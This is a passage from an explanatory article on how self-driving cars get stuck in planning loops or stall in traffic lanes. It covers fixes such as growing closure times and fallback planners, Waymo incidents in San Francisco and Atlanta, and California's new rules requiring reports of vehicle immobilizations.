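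That can create a larger loop. Suppose two streets lead to the destination, vans block both, and driving from one to the other takes six minutes. By the time the car has failed to get through the second street, the first is open again on its map, so it drives back and repeats the cycle forever. Doubling the closure time after each failure in the same street fixes the problem here. After two failures in each street, both are closed at once, and the planner has to find a third route or ask for help.

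**Random waiting** helps with loops that depend on timing. In the first version of the van example, the planner's six-second cycle matched the spacing of the oncoming cars. If the planner adds a random delay of zero to five whole seconds to each cycle, each check has a one in six chance of happening when the road is clear. After 25 checks, or about three and a half minutes, the chance that the car is still waiting is 1%. Random delays don't help against drivers who stop whenever the car noses out, because those drivers respond to the car's movement whenever it happens.

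**A fallback planner** is a second, usually simpler program that takes over when the main planner is stuck. It might reverse the car out of a tight spot, and the main planner might then drive straight back in. Alice's obstacle avoidance and path following worked against each other in a similar way. To prevent such a loop, the fallback planner can keep control until the remaining distance is at least 50 metres below its previous minimum. The two planners then can't alternate forever, although the fallback planner may get stuck itself.

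**Remote help** takes two forms under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver steers or brakes it in real time. An assistant can become part of a loop by repeatedly telling the car to try again, particularly if each request reaches a different person who doesn't know about the earlier ones. Senator Markey (2026) wrote in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, that companies' standards and qualifications for these assistants vary widely.

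Help may also be unavailable just when many cars need it. If 20 assistants each take three minutes per car and 1,000 cars request help at once, the last car waits two and a half hours. A San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An outage like that can stop the cars and cut them off from their assistants at the same time.

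### When a safe stop blocks the road

As a last resort, the car stops. The DMV's rules define a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping ends the loop, but the car makes no progress until somebody moves it or the software resumes the trip.

The definition concerns crashes, so a car stopped in a traffic lane can satisfy it while blocking everyone behind. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane and cannot get past it, 200 of them are waiting after 20 minutes. At seven metres each, the queue is 1.4 kilometres long and probably reaches across several junctions. Other automated cars in the queue may then exceed their time limits and stop as well.

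To get a California DMV permit for regular service, a company must describe how its cars come to a controlled stop after a dangerous system failure. This must include moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes, but only "to the extent practicable", and a narrow street may not have room for that.

Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at once during the December power cut in San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended its service that evening. First responders told a later city hearing that they had struggled to move stalled cars, and that in at least one case emergency personnel had spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching Waymo (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the cars eventually completed their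 trips and that Waymo has since updated them to handle dark traffic signals better. These trips would satisfy the property "the car eventually arrives" despite the stalls.

Since July 2026, California has required companies to certify that staff answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and can have a car moved. Companies must also direct their fleet out of an emergency area within two minutes of a request. The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the instruction, and a stuck car may be unable to follow it.

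The problem goes beyond one power cut. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses. On 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about interference with first responders. Its announcement of the letter listed cases where cars had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters.

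### Circling and stalled Waymos

Several well-known incidents look like non-rewarding loops from the outside. The public record does not show whether planner loops, fleet-routing decisions or something else caused them.

The complaints from Atlanta concerned Battleview Drive, a dead-end street. Residents told the local station WSB-TV that they had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but that large groups had been circling for only the last couple of weeks. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's reprint of the station's report, *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026), is dated 15 May, so the large groups probably began around the start of May. One neighbour estimated that 50 cars had come through between six and seven the previous morning. A neighbour also said that after a resident put a children-at-play sign in the street, eight Waymos were stuck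 at one point trying to turn round.

WSB-TV's crew saw only one Waymo circling, around mid-morning, with someone in the driver's seat. A resident's video is stronger evidence. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* reports that it shows more than a dozen cars driving in, turning at the end and leaving.

Waymo told WSB-TV that it had "already addressed this routing behavior", and told FOX 5 Atlanta and ABC News that it had worked with its "fleet partner" to do so. It also told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in busy areas so that they can respond quickly to demand. It did not say which routing behaviour had sent the cars to this street or how many were involved.

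These statements suggest a fault in where the cars were sent rather than in how they drove, but they don't settle it. If a dispatch system kept choosing the cul-de-sac as a waypoint, each planner may have correctly driven to its waypoint and then on to the next. California's rules also separate routing from driving, because they exclude the choice of destinations and waypoints from the definition of the driving task. The eight cars at the sign may have had a different problem, because they apparently could not complete a manoeuvre.

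The estimate of 50 could mean 50 different cars or a dozen cars making about four visits each. A detector in each car that flags repeated places would catch only the second case. To catch the first, the operator would need to count visits to each street across the whole fleet. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so empty driving alone is not a sign of a fault.

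Waymo said the Scottsdale ride was delayed by about five minutes, so a five-minute time limit might have missed the circling. A detector that counted laps would probably have raised an alarm sooner. The car later reached its destination, so if this was a loop, something ended it.

The traffic-light case comes from another driver's account. Wilson (2026), in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, reports that a woman waited behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights, for about 50 minutes, before calling 911. She posted her video on 20 May 2026, so the incident happened on or before that day. The 91-second video is too short to confirm how long she waited. Ten greens in 50 minutes would mean one every five minutes, which is unusually slow for a traffic light, so one of the figures may be wrong.

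Investigators could use the operator's logs to distinguish the possible causes. If a circling car received a new destination on every lap, the fault lies with dispatch. If the destination stayed the same and the remaining distance stopped falling, the fault is more likely to be in the planner, the route or the map.

### What companies have to report

Federal rules require companies to report crashes, so the federal figures leave out cars that block a road without hitting anything. Until 2026, California's DMV learned of stalled cars only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's paper. San Francisco's transport authority had collected emergency calls about stalled cars by January 2023. The stops lasted from minutes to hours. The authority thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, because most stops happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

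Under regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026, companies must now report "vehicle immobilizations". California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires monthly reports for driverless test cars, starting on 26 August, and quarterly reports for cars in regular service, with the first due by 30 September. Companies also report the miles their cars drive, so the DMV can calculate the number of immobilizations per mile.

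California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for how many minutes the car stood, what people or software did to move it, and whether it blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks. It has a separate code for several cars from one company stuck within 50 metres of each other. Two Waymos at the same traffic light would fit that code if they met the definition of an immobilization.

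The definition covers only a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and needs somebody to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that stands for 50 minutes and then drives off by itself doesn't count. The definition also appears to exclude a car that gets moving after a command from a remote assistant, but the form lists such commands among the ways of removing a car, so it is less clear whether that case counts.

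A car that keeps circling does not count as immobilized, however long it circles, because it never stops. Police can send companies notices of alleged traffic violations, but driving round a cul-de-sac is not normally a violation. The DMV's other reports cover collisions, hard braking, system failures and miles driven. The mileage report counts miles driven in circles the same as miles driven toward a destination.
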